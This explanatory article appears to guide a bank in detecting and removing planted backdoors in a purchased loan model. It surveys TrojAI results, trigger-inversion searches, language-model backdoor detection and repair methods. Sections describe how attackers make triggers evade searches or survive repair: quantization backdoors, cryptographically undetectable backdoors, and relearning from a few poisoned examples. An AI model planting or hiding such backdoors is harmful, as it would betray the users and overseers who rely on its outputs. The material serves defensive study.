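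However, these copies may still contain a backdoor if the suspect model has one, because brief retraining may not remove it. The procedure would then count every detection of the real backdoor as a false alarm, which could favour settings that miss it. The high detection rates in both studies suggest that this seldom happened in their experiments, where the triggers were planted by ordinary data poisoning. Neither study tested a backdoor designed to survive retraining.

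## When the search misses a backdoor that is there

Suppose the bank searches its loan model and finds nothing suspicious. How reassuring that is depends on how often the search misses a backdoor and how often it passes a clean model:

odds of a backdoor after a pass = odds before × (share of backdoored models missed / share of clean models passed).

In round 2 of TrojAI, ABS followed by EX-RAY missed 78 of 276 patch backdoors (28%) and passed 533 of 552 clean models (97%), so a model with a patch backdoor was 0.29 times as likely to pass as a clean one. If 1% of models on the market have a backdoor, a pass lowers the probability that the bank's model has one to 0.3%. If the bank already had reason to distrust its supplier and started at 50%, a pass lowers the probability to 23%.

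A miss rate also describes only the triggers in the test. An attacker who knows which search the bank uses can pick a trigger that the search tends to miss. If the search misses nearly all such triggers, the ratio is close to 1 and the bank learns almost nothing from a pass.

### Seventeen rounds of TrojAI

The TrojAI programme provides the broadest evidence on misses. Its test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, ranging from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each round covered one kind of task. The team published some models for competitors to practise on and kept the rest on its own servers, where it ran the submitted detectors without internet access. For each hidden model, a detector had to return the probability of a backdoor. Early rounds had 1,000 or more practice models, but some later ones had only a handful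 because the organisers wanted detectors that could work with little data.

The programme scored these probabilities by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5, and by cross-entropy, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answers 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that. Cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily. If a model has a backdoor, an answer of 10% scores 2.3 and an answer of 0.1% scores 6.9. Competitors learned to avoid extreme answers, and the programme eventually made AUC its main measure.

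Reese and colleagues list 30 results under trigger inversion, from teams at Purdue University, Indiana University and the research institute SRI. The table gives the AUC range for each kind of model.

| Kind of model | Rounds | Purdue | Indiana | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Text tasks | 5 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.85 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93–0.96 | – | – |
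| Simulated agents | 2 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Android malware | 1 | – | – | 0.99 |
| Network traffic | 1 | – | – | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

Cross-entropy varied far more, from 0.06 to 6.19. The worst value came from an Indiana detector with an AUC of 0.71. It ranked the models better than chance, but its probabilities scored much worse than a constant 50% would have.

Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. This fairly summarises the table, but the perfect scores come from methods that do not reconstruct a trigger. For the simulated agents, SRI measured how each part of an agent's surroundings affected its decisions, and found that a backdoored agent lacked the normal aversion to lava. For the language models, Purdue searched for the attacker's chosen output, while SRI looked for text that the model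 had memorised unusually well.

The language-model round was also small and easy. It had 12 test models, and a backdoored model would often output the rest of its trigger phrase when given the first word. The test team later designed subtler backdoors, but the list has no score for the later detection round on language models.

For images, ordinary text tasks and object detection, the best AUC in each round was between 0.86 and 0.96. A detector with an AUC of 0.92 that flags 5% of clean models would still miss about 37% of the backdoored ones, if the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two normal distributions with the same spread.

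A buyer with one model also cannot use AUC to decide where to set the threshold. Qiu and colleagues had this problem with the meta neural analysis of Xu, Wang and colleagues, which compares a suspect model with many small reference models. They found that it had a good AUC but could not reliably classify a single given model.

### The rounds closest to tables

Two of the malware rounds used feature vectors, which resemble rows of a table. In one, small networks of 2 to 7 layers classified PDF files as harmless or malicious using 135 numbers, such as the page count. A trigger fixed the values of 3 to 30 features, and the test team kept only the altered rows that could describe a real PDF. This is the TrojAI round most like the bank's problem, but no team has a trigger-inversion score for it.

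Other methods did well on the PDF models. A classifier trained on weight statistics from other models, some clean and some backdoored, reached an AUC of 0.99. SRI's own weight-based detectors scored 0.67 and 0.80, and a version that also examined how the weights responded to triggered inputs reached 0.91. To use such a detector, the bank would first have to train a collection of clean and backdoored loan models.

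The Android round used yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests access to text messages. Triggers could change only features that an app's developer can set in its manifest, the file that lists the permissions and hardware the app needs. SRI's AUC of 0.99 over 120 test models is the best result on table-like data. Reese and colleagues do not explain in their chapter on trigger inversion how SRI obtained it, and weight statistics did equally well, so the result is weak evidence that a trigger search works on tables.

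In the network-traffic round, the models received the first 784 bytes of a connection as a 28 × 28 grey image, so the data had no individually meaningful columns. SRI's AUC was 0.71. Its cross-entropy was 0.65, which is barely better than always answering 50%. With only 48 test models, the true AUC could be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.86. Weight statistics scored 0.72 in the same round, so the difficulty was probably not specific to trigger inversion.

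None of these TrojAI rounds used tables that mix numerical and categorical columns, as the loan data do, so they don't measure how often trigger inversion misses backdoors in models trained on such tables.

### Triggers that do not fit the search

Most searches rely on the trigger being small. In the CIFAR-10 comparison with ABS, where most triggers covered about 6% of the image, Neural Cleanse missed the target class in at least 27% of models. In a table, a sensitive feature can make even a three-column trigger too large to find.

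Neural Cleanse also looks for a patch that is the same in every image. In the BTI-DBF paper's retest, it did little better than guessing on warping triggers (16%) and on triggers that differ from image to image (18%).

A trigger can also be split between two kinds of input. In a model that answers questions about pictures, an attacker can plant a backdoor that responds only when the picture and the question each contain part of the trigger. A search that examines only one kind of input therefore gets no sign of progress. SRI's method, TIJO, searches both at once, and raised the AUC on such models from 0.6 to 0.92. A column sweep also gets no sign of progress when a loan trigger needs two columns, because it tests them one at a time.

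Many TrojAI triggers worked on inputs from only one victim class. With ten equally common classes, such a trigger works on one of the nine non-target classes, or about 11% of the non-target images. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger that works on more than 99% of those images, so it is unlikely to return this one.

A defender can instead search each pair of victim and target classes, but ten classes then require 90 searches instead of 10. Searching took even longer in object detection, where a model finds and labels several objects in one picture and the search must also decide where to put the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed an average of 50 hours per model in one round, when the limit was 10 minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by searching only the most promising pairs and objects.

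For loan approvals, the only victim class is "refuse", but a trigger might work only for some refused applicants, such as those who rent. The bank can reduce the risk of missing such a trigger by repeating the search on subgroups of its clean rows, but this takes more computing time and produces more false alarms.

Gradient-based searches also need the model to respond to imperfect copies of the trigger. The optimiser can improve a patch step by step if half of it already raises the probability of the target class, but the gradient gives little guidance if only the exact pattern works. Hwang and Seok cite two attacks, GRASP and BELT, that reduce the model's response to near copies while the planted trigger keeps working.

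This problem also affected the object-detection rounds. Even ODSCAN often recovered triggers that worked only 50 to 70% of the time, and patches found in clean models could also work more than 50% of the time. ODSCAN therefore had to use the model's confidence as well as the success rate.

An optimiser has even less to guide it in text, because there are no intermediate steps between one word and another. On 125 large language models, five existing search methods adapted to the task had an average AUC of 0.61. Purdue's BAIT, which searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger, averaged 0.98. BAIT's developers adapted the other methods themselves, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

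Finally, the bank may search one version of the model and later run another. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, showed that a model can pass four detectors before routine conversion to a lower-precision format and have a working backdoor afterwards. The bank should search the converted model as well.

### The same search can give different answers

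Purdue and Indiana tested the same hidden models in three of the image rounds, both using methods that count as trigger inversion. Purdue's AUCs were 0.91, 0.92 and 0.90, while Indiana's were 0.71, 0.65 and 0.61. So a bank that knows only that its supplier "used trigger inversion" knows very little about the likely miss rate.

A search can also miss a backdoor by ruling out classes too early. In one TrojAI model, the reconstructed trigger for the target class remained larger than those for many other classes until the fifth round of optimisation. A search that kept only the classes with the smallest early triggers would have dropped the target class. Neural Cleanse's shortcut for models with many classes relies on such an early ranking. Purdue's K-Arm also uses how quickly each trigger is shrinking, which let it find this backdoor. It still took 62 to 99% less scanning time than methods that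 search every class.

Detectors also often failed to generalize to new models. The TrojAI test team ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. Some detectors from the team that included Purdue did well in round 3 and maintained that performance on round 2 models, but none of them did well on round 4 models. That team's round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 models and reasonably well on round 3 models, so experience with more kinds of models helped. The test team found no sign that competitors had tuned their detectors to the hidden models through repeated submissions.

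Some misses are due to chance. In the yellow rectangle example, Neural Cleanse found a pattern close to the planted trigger from 60% of random starting points. If the runs are independent, the chance that five all miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Repeating the search is therefore an easy precaution, but it does not help if the trigger violates an assumption of the search, because every run then fails for the same reason.

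### Text classifiers in 2026

One way around the lack of gradients in text is to have a language model propose the triggers. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, did this for classifiers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data and find the 5% of texts on which its confidence varies most early in training. The most common label among them is taken as the target class.
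2. Show texts with that label to a large language model, Llama-3.3-70B, and ask it to describe any pattern that could be a trigger.
3. Have it add the pattern to texts with other labels, run the classifier on them, and use the classifier's loss to improve the description. Repeat this step several times.
4. Retrain the classifier on texts that contain the pattern but have their correct labels.

In one example, the language model found the trigger "cf" within three rounds, using about 3,600 tokens. Across three data sets and four attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 93% to 14%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 89%. The next best defence left a success rate of 28%.

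Averaged over the data sets, the attack's remaining success rate was 5% when the trigger was a fixed sentence, 15% for a rare word, and 19% each for a biblical writing style and a particular sentence structure. The last two have no fixed wording to recover. On film reviews with the sentence-structure trigger, accuracy on clean inputs also dropped from 91% to 70%.

These results do not apply to the bank's situation, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the defender has the training data, including the poisoned part. In their main tests, 20% of the data was poisoned, which gives the language model many examples of the trigger to learn from. *CSO-LLM*, which needs no poisoned data, is closer to what a buyer could use.

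A search can sometimes detect a backdoor without reconstructing the complete trigger. Purdue's PICCOLO estimates how likely each word in the vocabulary is to belong to a trigger, then checks whether the classifier reacts unusually strongly to any of the likely words. It reached an AUC of around 0.9 in tests that included 3,839 models from three TrojAI rounds.

### How many queries a working trigger takes

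In October 2026, Hwang and Seok studied how many times a defender who sees only the predicted class must run a model to find a working trigger. Each query applies one candidate trigger to one input. The defender succeeds by naming any candidate whose attack success rate is at least a chosen threshold.

Their baseline is random sampling. Let ρ be the share of candidates that work, and suppose every candidate's success rate is at least η away from the threshold. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to test

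L = (1/ρ)·ln(2/δ) candidates on r = (1/(2η²))·ln(4L/δ) inputs each,

with both numbers rounded up. Take δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1. If one candidate in 10,000 works, the defender needs about 27 million queries, which take 27 seconds at a million predictions per second. If only one of the 50 billion settings for three loan columns works, the same procedure takes about nine years. The number of alternatives that also activate the backdoor therefore matters enormously.

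A defender who uses earlier answers to choose each query can do much better than random sampling, but how much better depends on what the defender learns from failed attempts. Hwang and Seok demonstrate this with two invented families of backdoored models, FAST and SLOW. The defender knows every model in the family but not which one is in use, and each model has exactly one working trigger. Each candidate trigger has the same success rate on corresponding models in the two families. Averaged over all the models, each query also returns each class equally often in both families.

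In FAST, the wrong answers act like binary digits. One query splits most of the possible models into two equal groups, the next splits each group again, and so on. In SLOW, the overall counts are the same, but within one large group of models a query can do no more than single out one model. In the worst case, each answer eliminates only one possibility. The table gives the number of queries that guarantees success:

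| Possible models | FAST | SLOW | Either family, if the defender learns only "target class or not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,536 | 10 | 511 | 1,535 |

Hwang and Seok confirmed the first three rows with trained image classifiers. They also proved that a large gap remains even if the defender accepts some fixed probability of failure, and that the gap does not depend on each model having only one working trigger.

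The result shows that a backdoor's success rate does not determine how hard it is to find. It does not estimate how many queries it takes to find a real backdoor, because no defender has a complete list of possible models and the two families were built only as a counterexample.

The last column is still a warning for the bank, because a loan model that returns only "approve" or "refuse" gives this kind of yes-or-no answer. A failed trigger then reveals nothing about which one to try next. Access to the model's scores, or better still its weights, gives a search much more information.

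### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Hwang and Seok limit the number of queries but allow unlimited computation. Goldwasser and colleagues instead assume in their proofs that the defender has limited computation. Their backdoor, which is based on digital signatures, can be added to any classifier. Finding an input that activates it would mean forging a signature, and an optimiser gets no feedback when an input comes close.

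The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe. It also assumes that the defender has a realistic amount of computing time and can query the model but not inspect its weights. A defender who could inspect the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

Goldwasser and colleagues have a separate construction that stays hidden even from a defender who has the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks built on random features, and it also assumes that a problem related to lattice cryptography is hard. They did not prove that an attacker can hide a backdoor this well in every type of network, including the deep networks most buyers use.

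Ordinary backdoors can still be detected despite the proofs. Most experiments plant backdoors by poisoning the training data, and the TrojAI teams found many of these. But the proofs show that no efficient search is guaranteed to find every possible backdoor, so passing a search can never certify a model from a supplier who controlled its training.

A defender may still be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. For example, rounding the requested loan amount disables a trigger in its last digits. According to Reese and colleagues, work by Goldwasser and others provides evidence that repairing a model could avoid some of the difficulties of perfect detection. TrojAI added rounds on repair in its final year.

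## Cleansing the model and checking that the backdoor is gone

Suppose the bank has found a trigger that it believes the company planted, and it can't easily replace the model. It can now try a repair, and it needs a way to judge the result. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* gives the score that the programme used in its repair rounds:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before),

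where ASR is the attack success rate. A perfect repair scores 1. A repair that halves the attack success rate and costs a tenth of the accuracy scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. In a snapshot of the results for language models from December 2024, the best repair scored 0.52.

The test team could calculate this score because it had planted the triggers. The bank has only the recovered trigger, so its score may overstate how well the repair worked. The score is also meaningless for a clean model, whose attack success rate may be close to zero before any repair. TrojAI therefore tracked the accuracy of repaired clean models separately, and a bank that is unsure of its diagnosis should give that accuracy equal weight.

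### Repairs that use the recovered trigger

Wang and colleagues tested three repairs on the six models from which Neural Cleanse had recovered triggers.

The mildest remedy is a filter, which doesn't change the model. The defender takes the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the recovered trigger, measures their average activation on each incoming input, and blocks the input if that average exceeds a threshold. The defender needs only clean inputs to set the threshold. When the filter blocked 5% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1.7% of triggered images in the four models whose trigger was a white square, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models. A bank could have a person review the blocked applications while it works on the model.

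Pruning sets the output of selected neurons to zero. Wang and colleagues started with the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger and stopped once that trigger no longer worked. In the traffic sign model, they had to prune about 30% of the layer to bring the attack success rate close to zero, and accuracy fell by 5 percentage points. The top 1% of neurons had been enough to activate the backdoor, but many others could still activate it after those were pruned.

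The effect of pruning depends heavily on which layer is pruned. In YouTube Face, the second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, and pruning it cut accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead brought the attack success rate below 1% in all four models with a white square and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8 points. In Trojan Square, pruning 30% of the second-to-last layer reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time, so a defender who tested only the recovered trigger would have thought the repair was nearly complete.

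The third repair, unlearning, trains the model to give correct answers even when the trigger is present:

1. Take a clean, correctly labelled sample equal to 10% of the original training data.
2. Add the recovered trigger to 20% of the sample, and keep the correct labels.
3. Train the model on the whole sample for one epoch, which is one pass through the data.

For a model trained on 100,000 loans, this means 10,000 loans, 2,000 of them with the trigger. The table gives the success rate of the *original* trigger after this procedure and after two variants of it. (For PubFig, which has few images, Wang and colleagues used all the training data.)

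| Model | Before | Recovered trigger | Original trigger | Clean data only | Accuracy before → after, recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% | 98.5% → 97.7% |
| GTSRB | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% | 96.5% → 92.9% |
| YouTube Face | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 97.5% → 97.9% |
| PubFig | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% | 95.7% → 97.4% |
| Trojan Square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% | 70.8% → 79.2% |
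| Trojan Watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.4% → 78.8% |

Unlearning worked about as well with the recovered trigger as with the original, even in Trojan Square, where pruning had failed. In the four models with a white square, the trigger was essential, because further training on clean data alone hardly weakened the backdoor. In the Trojan models, training on clean data alone produced most or all of the effect.

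The changes in accuracy seem to have little to do with the trigger. The traffic sign model lost 3.6 points after unlearning and 4.5 points when the extra training used only clean images. The Trojan models gained about as much from clean images as from unlearning.

One round of searching and unlearning removes only the trigger that the search found. Wang and colleagues planted nine backdoors in the traffic sign model, each triggered by a white square in a different position and all with the same target class. The first round removed one. After three rounds, each of the nine triggers worked less than 5% of the time.

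### Pruning without a trigger

Fine-Pruning is a way to remove a backdoor without recovering its trigger. It is based on the idea that a backdoor uses neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean data through the model, prunes neurons starting with the least active, and then trains the remaining network on clean data to restore the lost accuracy.

Pleiter and colleagues tried this on an FT-Transformer trained on the forest data, with a one-column trigger. They pruned only the feed-forward layers, which process each column's vector separately, because a one-column trigger shouldn't depend on the attention layers that combine columns. Pruning the attention layers as well doubled the loss of accuracy. Afterwards they fine-tuned the model using 20,000 clean rows, keeping a fifth for validation.

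| Measure | Before the repair | Once pruned | Once fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.7% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Clean accuracy | 95.4% | 70.2% | 92.1% |

The share of wrong answers rose from 4.6% to 7.9%, so the repaired model makes about 70% more mistakes. Pleiter and colleagues nevertheless call the final loss of accuracy, 3.3 percentage points, small.

The larger problem is knowing when to stop pruning. Accuracy fell steadily from the start, while the attack success rate stayed high until about 20% of the neurons had been pruned and approached zero only when about half had been. The backdoor evidently shared neurons with the normal task. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only accuracy, which doesn't show when the backdoor stops working. Someone who stopped at the first serious loss of accuracy would have damaged the model without removing the backdoor.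 Pleiter and colleagues could stop at the right point because they knew the trigger, so their result is close to a best case.

A defender could also track how well a recovered trigger still works as the model is pruned. In Wang and colleagues' traffic sign model, the recovered and original triggers lost their effect at a similar rate, but in the Trojan Square model they did not, so the recovered trigger isn't always a reliable guide to the original.

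*CatBack* tested Fine-Pruning against its own attack. It pruned 90% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers, plus the second-to-last layer in SAINT, and fine-tuned for five epochs. Each table cell gives the value before and after Fine-Pruning.

| Data set | FT-Transformer: attack success | FT-Transformer: accuracy | SAINT: attack success | SAINT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Card Fraud | 99.98% → 0.15% | 99.95% → 99.95% | 99.87% → 91.49% | 99.94% → 99.95% |
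| Bank Marketing | 99.91% → 23.29% | 86.43% → 80.92% | 100% → 99.96% | 85.85% → 86.94% |
| Adult Census Income | 99.62% → 25.43% | 86.35% → 85.28% | 93.38% → 84.34% | 85.74% → 87.90% |
| Higgs Boson | 100% → 63.99% | 83.96% → 77.24% | 99.95% → 77.67% | 80.64% → 78.89% |
| Poker Hand | 99.90% → 74.91% | 99.96% → 67.55% | 100% → 66.41% | 99.99% → 99.96% |
| Forest Cover Type | 100% → 98.74% | 96.28% → 79.34% | 99.97% → 65.50% | 96.73% → 90.55% |

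The repair clearly succeeded in one model out of twelve. *CatBack* suggests that large or complicated data sets occupy more neurons, which makes the backdoor harder to separate. That fits the FT-Transformer results, but it can't be the full explanation, because the backdoor also survived in SAINT on the credit card data. The backdoor may also have survived because the trigger spans many columns and the unpruned attention layers carry part of it. Pleiter and colleagues suggest pruning attention layers when the trigger is larger.

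Fine-Pruning left an attack success rate of 4.2% in Pleiter and colleagues' forest model and 98.74% in *CatBack*'s, although both were FT-Transformers. The experiments differ in the trigger, the target class, the amount of pruning and the fine-tuning, so the results don't show which difference mattered. One likely factor is that *CatBack* calculates its trigger to push rows towards the target class in a model trained on clean data. If the trigger already has a strong effect on such a model, there is no reason to expect fine-tuning on clean data to remove it.

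### Unlearning a natural trigger

If the recovered trigger was natural, unlearning makes the model rely less on a feature it needs for accurate predictions. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose the clean loan model approves everyone who earns at least 30,000, and this rule is right for every applicant. The search returns "set income to 40,000", and the bank mistakes it for a planted trigger. The bank has 10,000 loans to repair the model with. Half of the applicants should be refused and half approved, and 500 of those who should be approved actually earn 40,000.

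Following the recipe, the bank picks 2,000 loans at random, changes the income in each to 40,000, and keeps the labels. About 1,000 of these rows are labelled "refuse" and about 1,000 "approve". The roughly 400 unaltered loans of people who really earn 40,000 are also labelled "approve". Income no longer determines the label for these rows, so the model has to use another column. Suppose the next best column records missed payments, and that 70% of the applicants who should be refused have missed payments, compared with 30% of the others.

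| Training rows with an income of 40,000 | Label "refuse" | Label "approve" | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a missed payment | 700 | 420 | refuse |
| Without a missed payment | 300 | 980 | approve |

The repaired model refuses 30% of the genuine applicants who earn 40,000, all of whom would have repaid. These 150 wrong refusals among 10,000 applicants lower overall accuracy by only 1.5 points, but accuracy in the affected group drops from 100% to 70%. These figures assume a network flexible enough to treat 40,000 as a special case. A smoother network would also wrongly refuse some applicants with similar incomes.

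Repeating the procedure makes things worse, because the next search can return an income of 45,000, which works just as well, and the bank would unlearn that too. Repeated rounds eventually remove a set of planted triggers, as they did with the nine white squares, but they would gradually train this model to ignore income.

Repairing wrongly flagged classes did much less damage in Wang and colleagues' face models, where accuracy fell by less than 1%. A small patch leaves most of a face visible, so the model can still learn the right answer from the remaining pixels, whereas overwriting income deletes information the right answer depends on.

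In the closest experiment on table-like data, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, repaired malware classifiers that read lists of a program's features. On EMBER, a collection of Windows programs with 2,351 features each, the attacker builds the trigger from features that already point towards "harmless", so even a clean model misclassified up to 90% of triggered malware. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data and four variants of it all left the attack success rate above 99%. The PBP method reduced it to between 15% and 18% by identifying suspect neurons and, in alternate rounds of fine-tuning, moving their weights in the opposite direction from normal training.

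That is far below the rate for a clean model, so PBP must have weakened the natural trigger along with the planted one. Accuracy fell from about 99% to 96.5%, which more than triples the number of mistakes. Most of this loss probably comes from the method itself rather than from weakening the natural trigger, because PBP also lowered accuracy by nearly 2 points on a set of Android apps where the trigger had no effect on a clean model.

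The bank should therefore find out where a trigger comes from before unlearning it. If it can't, adding a filter or limiting the accepted values does less harm than changing the weights and is easy to undo.

### Other triggers after the repair

A repair can stop the known trigger from working and still leave the model open to other triggers. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that this is the normal outcome. They planted four kinds of backdoor in two types of image network, trained on three data sets, and repaired the models in several ways. One method, unlearning, trained the models for five epochs on data in which 10% of the images carried the exact original trigger and their correct labels. This brought the trigger's success rate close to chance, except for the attack that uses a different trigger for each image.

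They then looked for alternative triggers. They averaged the model's internal activations over triggered images and over clean ones, and took the difference as the direction d in which the backdoor moves an image. For each new image x, their search makes small pixel changes that maximise

−ℓ(t, f(x)) + β·(φ(x)·d),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy, t the target class and φ(x) the activations. The first term rewards the target class, and the second rewards movement along d, with β setting its weight.

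The table shows two other repairs on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy. BAN's repair fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons. NAD (Neural Attention Distillation) trains the model to imitate the internal activity of a clean one.

| Attack | After BAN: known trigger | After BAN: guided search | After NAD: known trigger | After NAD: guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
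| Blend (faint image over the whole picture) | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| WaNet (warping) | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Input-Aware (a different trigger for each image) | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

Unlearning the alternative triggers didn't help much either. After this repair, a new search on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 still succeeded on 95 to 99% of images for three of the four attacks, without changing any pixel value by more than 8 out of 255.

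Abad, Franch and colleagues conclude that the backdoor survives as a region inside the network, and that removing one trigger blocks only one way of reaching it. Their results don't establish this, because the search calculates a separate change for every image. Such changes are much more like adversarial examples than triggers, and clean networks have adversarial examples too. An ordinary targeted attack that ignored d reached the target class on 98% of images in the unrepaired patch model. The study found that the original triggers worked no better than chance on clean models, but it doesn't report the comparison that matters, which is the guided search on clean models.

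An earlier study, *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024), did make that kind of comparison. It looked for one fixed adjustment to the original trigger that would make it work again on many images. After Neural Cleanse had repaired a patch backdoor, the original trigger worked 2% of the time and the adjusted one 97%. But averaged over four combinations of network and data set, adjusted triggers worked on 79% of images in repaired models and 62% in clean ones. Most of the effect therefore also occurs in models that never had a backdoor. The 17-point gap suggests that part of the backdoor remains after repair, and on one data set the gap reached 31 points.

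In the same experiments, Neural Cleanse left the success rates of four of the seven attacks unchanged, at between 97% and 99.8%, presumably because it had found no trigger to unlearn.

A better way to check for remnants of a backdoor is to see how quickly a repaired model relearns it. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained repaired models for five epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of which carried the trigger and the target label. Clean models learned almost nothing of the backdoor from so few examples. Models repaired by current methods quickly recovered it, and for two of the best methods the attack success rate rose by more than 80 points on average. Models that had unlearned the backdoor with the exact original trigger barely recovered it. In one set of CIFAR-10 models, their average attack success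 rate was 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after the retraining.

Min and colleagues explain the difference by mixing the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, and the repaired one, W₁:

W = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁.

With most repairs, the backdoor was coming back when the mixture was half and half, but with exact unlearning it stayed inactive until more than 80% of the weights came from the backdoored model. The other repairs had stopped too close to their starting point, W₀. Min and colleagues therefore calculate each training step at a point slightly back towards W₀, which forces the repair to go further. With triggers recovered by BTI-DBF, the attack's average success rate was 2.2% after this repair and 4.6% after retraining, and accuracy fell by about 2 points.

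These findings are compatible with those of Abad, Franch and colleagues if exact unlearning removes the planted connection but leaves the network's ordinary weaknesses in place. The quick relearning matters most to the bank if the same company will also update the model next year, because a handful of poisoned loans could then restore the backdoor.

### Testing the repaired model

The bank can't measure the original trigger's success rate, and a low rate for the recovered trigger is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, because the repair trained the model on exactly that trigger. A better test uses clean loans that weren't used in the search or the repair, and compares the repaired model with the original and with reference models known to be clean.

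1. **Search again.** The bank repeats the trigger search on the repaired model, from several random starting points and preferably with a second method. If a new trigger turns up, it has to check the origin of that one as well.
2. **Vary the recovered trigger.** It shifts each value a little, leaves out one column at a time, and tries other combinations in the same columns. With ten values in each of three columns, there are only 1,000 settings to test.
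3. **Compare with the reference models.** A changed trigger that gets 60% of refused applicants approved is alarming if the rate in clean models is 5%, but not if it is 58%. Without this step, the bank would repeat the main weakness of the experiments on alternative triggers.
4. **Try to bring the backdoor back.** On a copy of the repaired model, it trains briefly on a few loans that carry the recovered trigger and the label "approve". If the copy learns the trigger much faster than a reference model does, the repair was probably shallow. This adapts Min and colleagues' test, which used the real trigger, and nobody has tried it on loan data.
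5. **Check accuracy by subgroup.** The bank compares the original and repaired models within income bands, credit grades and types of housing, and especially among real applicants who have the values in the recovered trigger.

The last check matters because overall accuracy can hide a serious loss. The target class in Pleiter and colleagues' forest model is so rare that a repaired version could misclassify every row in that class and lose only about 1.6 points of overall accuracy. In the income example, 150 applicants wrongly refused because of the repair would look like a minor loss unless someone looked separately at the people who earn 40,000.

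Small groups make the comparison noisy. With 200 applicants and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the bank would notice a fall from 100% to 70% but could easily miss a fall of 2 points. The bank can compare the models more precisely by running both on the same applicants and reading the files of those whose decision changed. If most of them are creditworthy people whom the repaired model now refuses, the repair has probably removed a valid pattern from the model.
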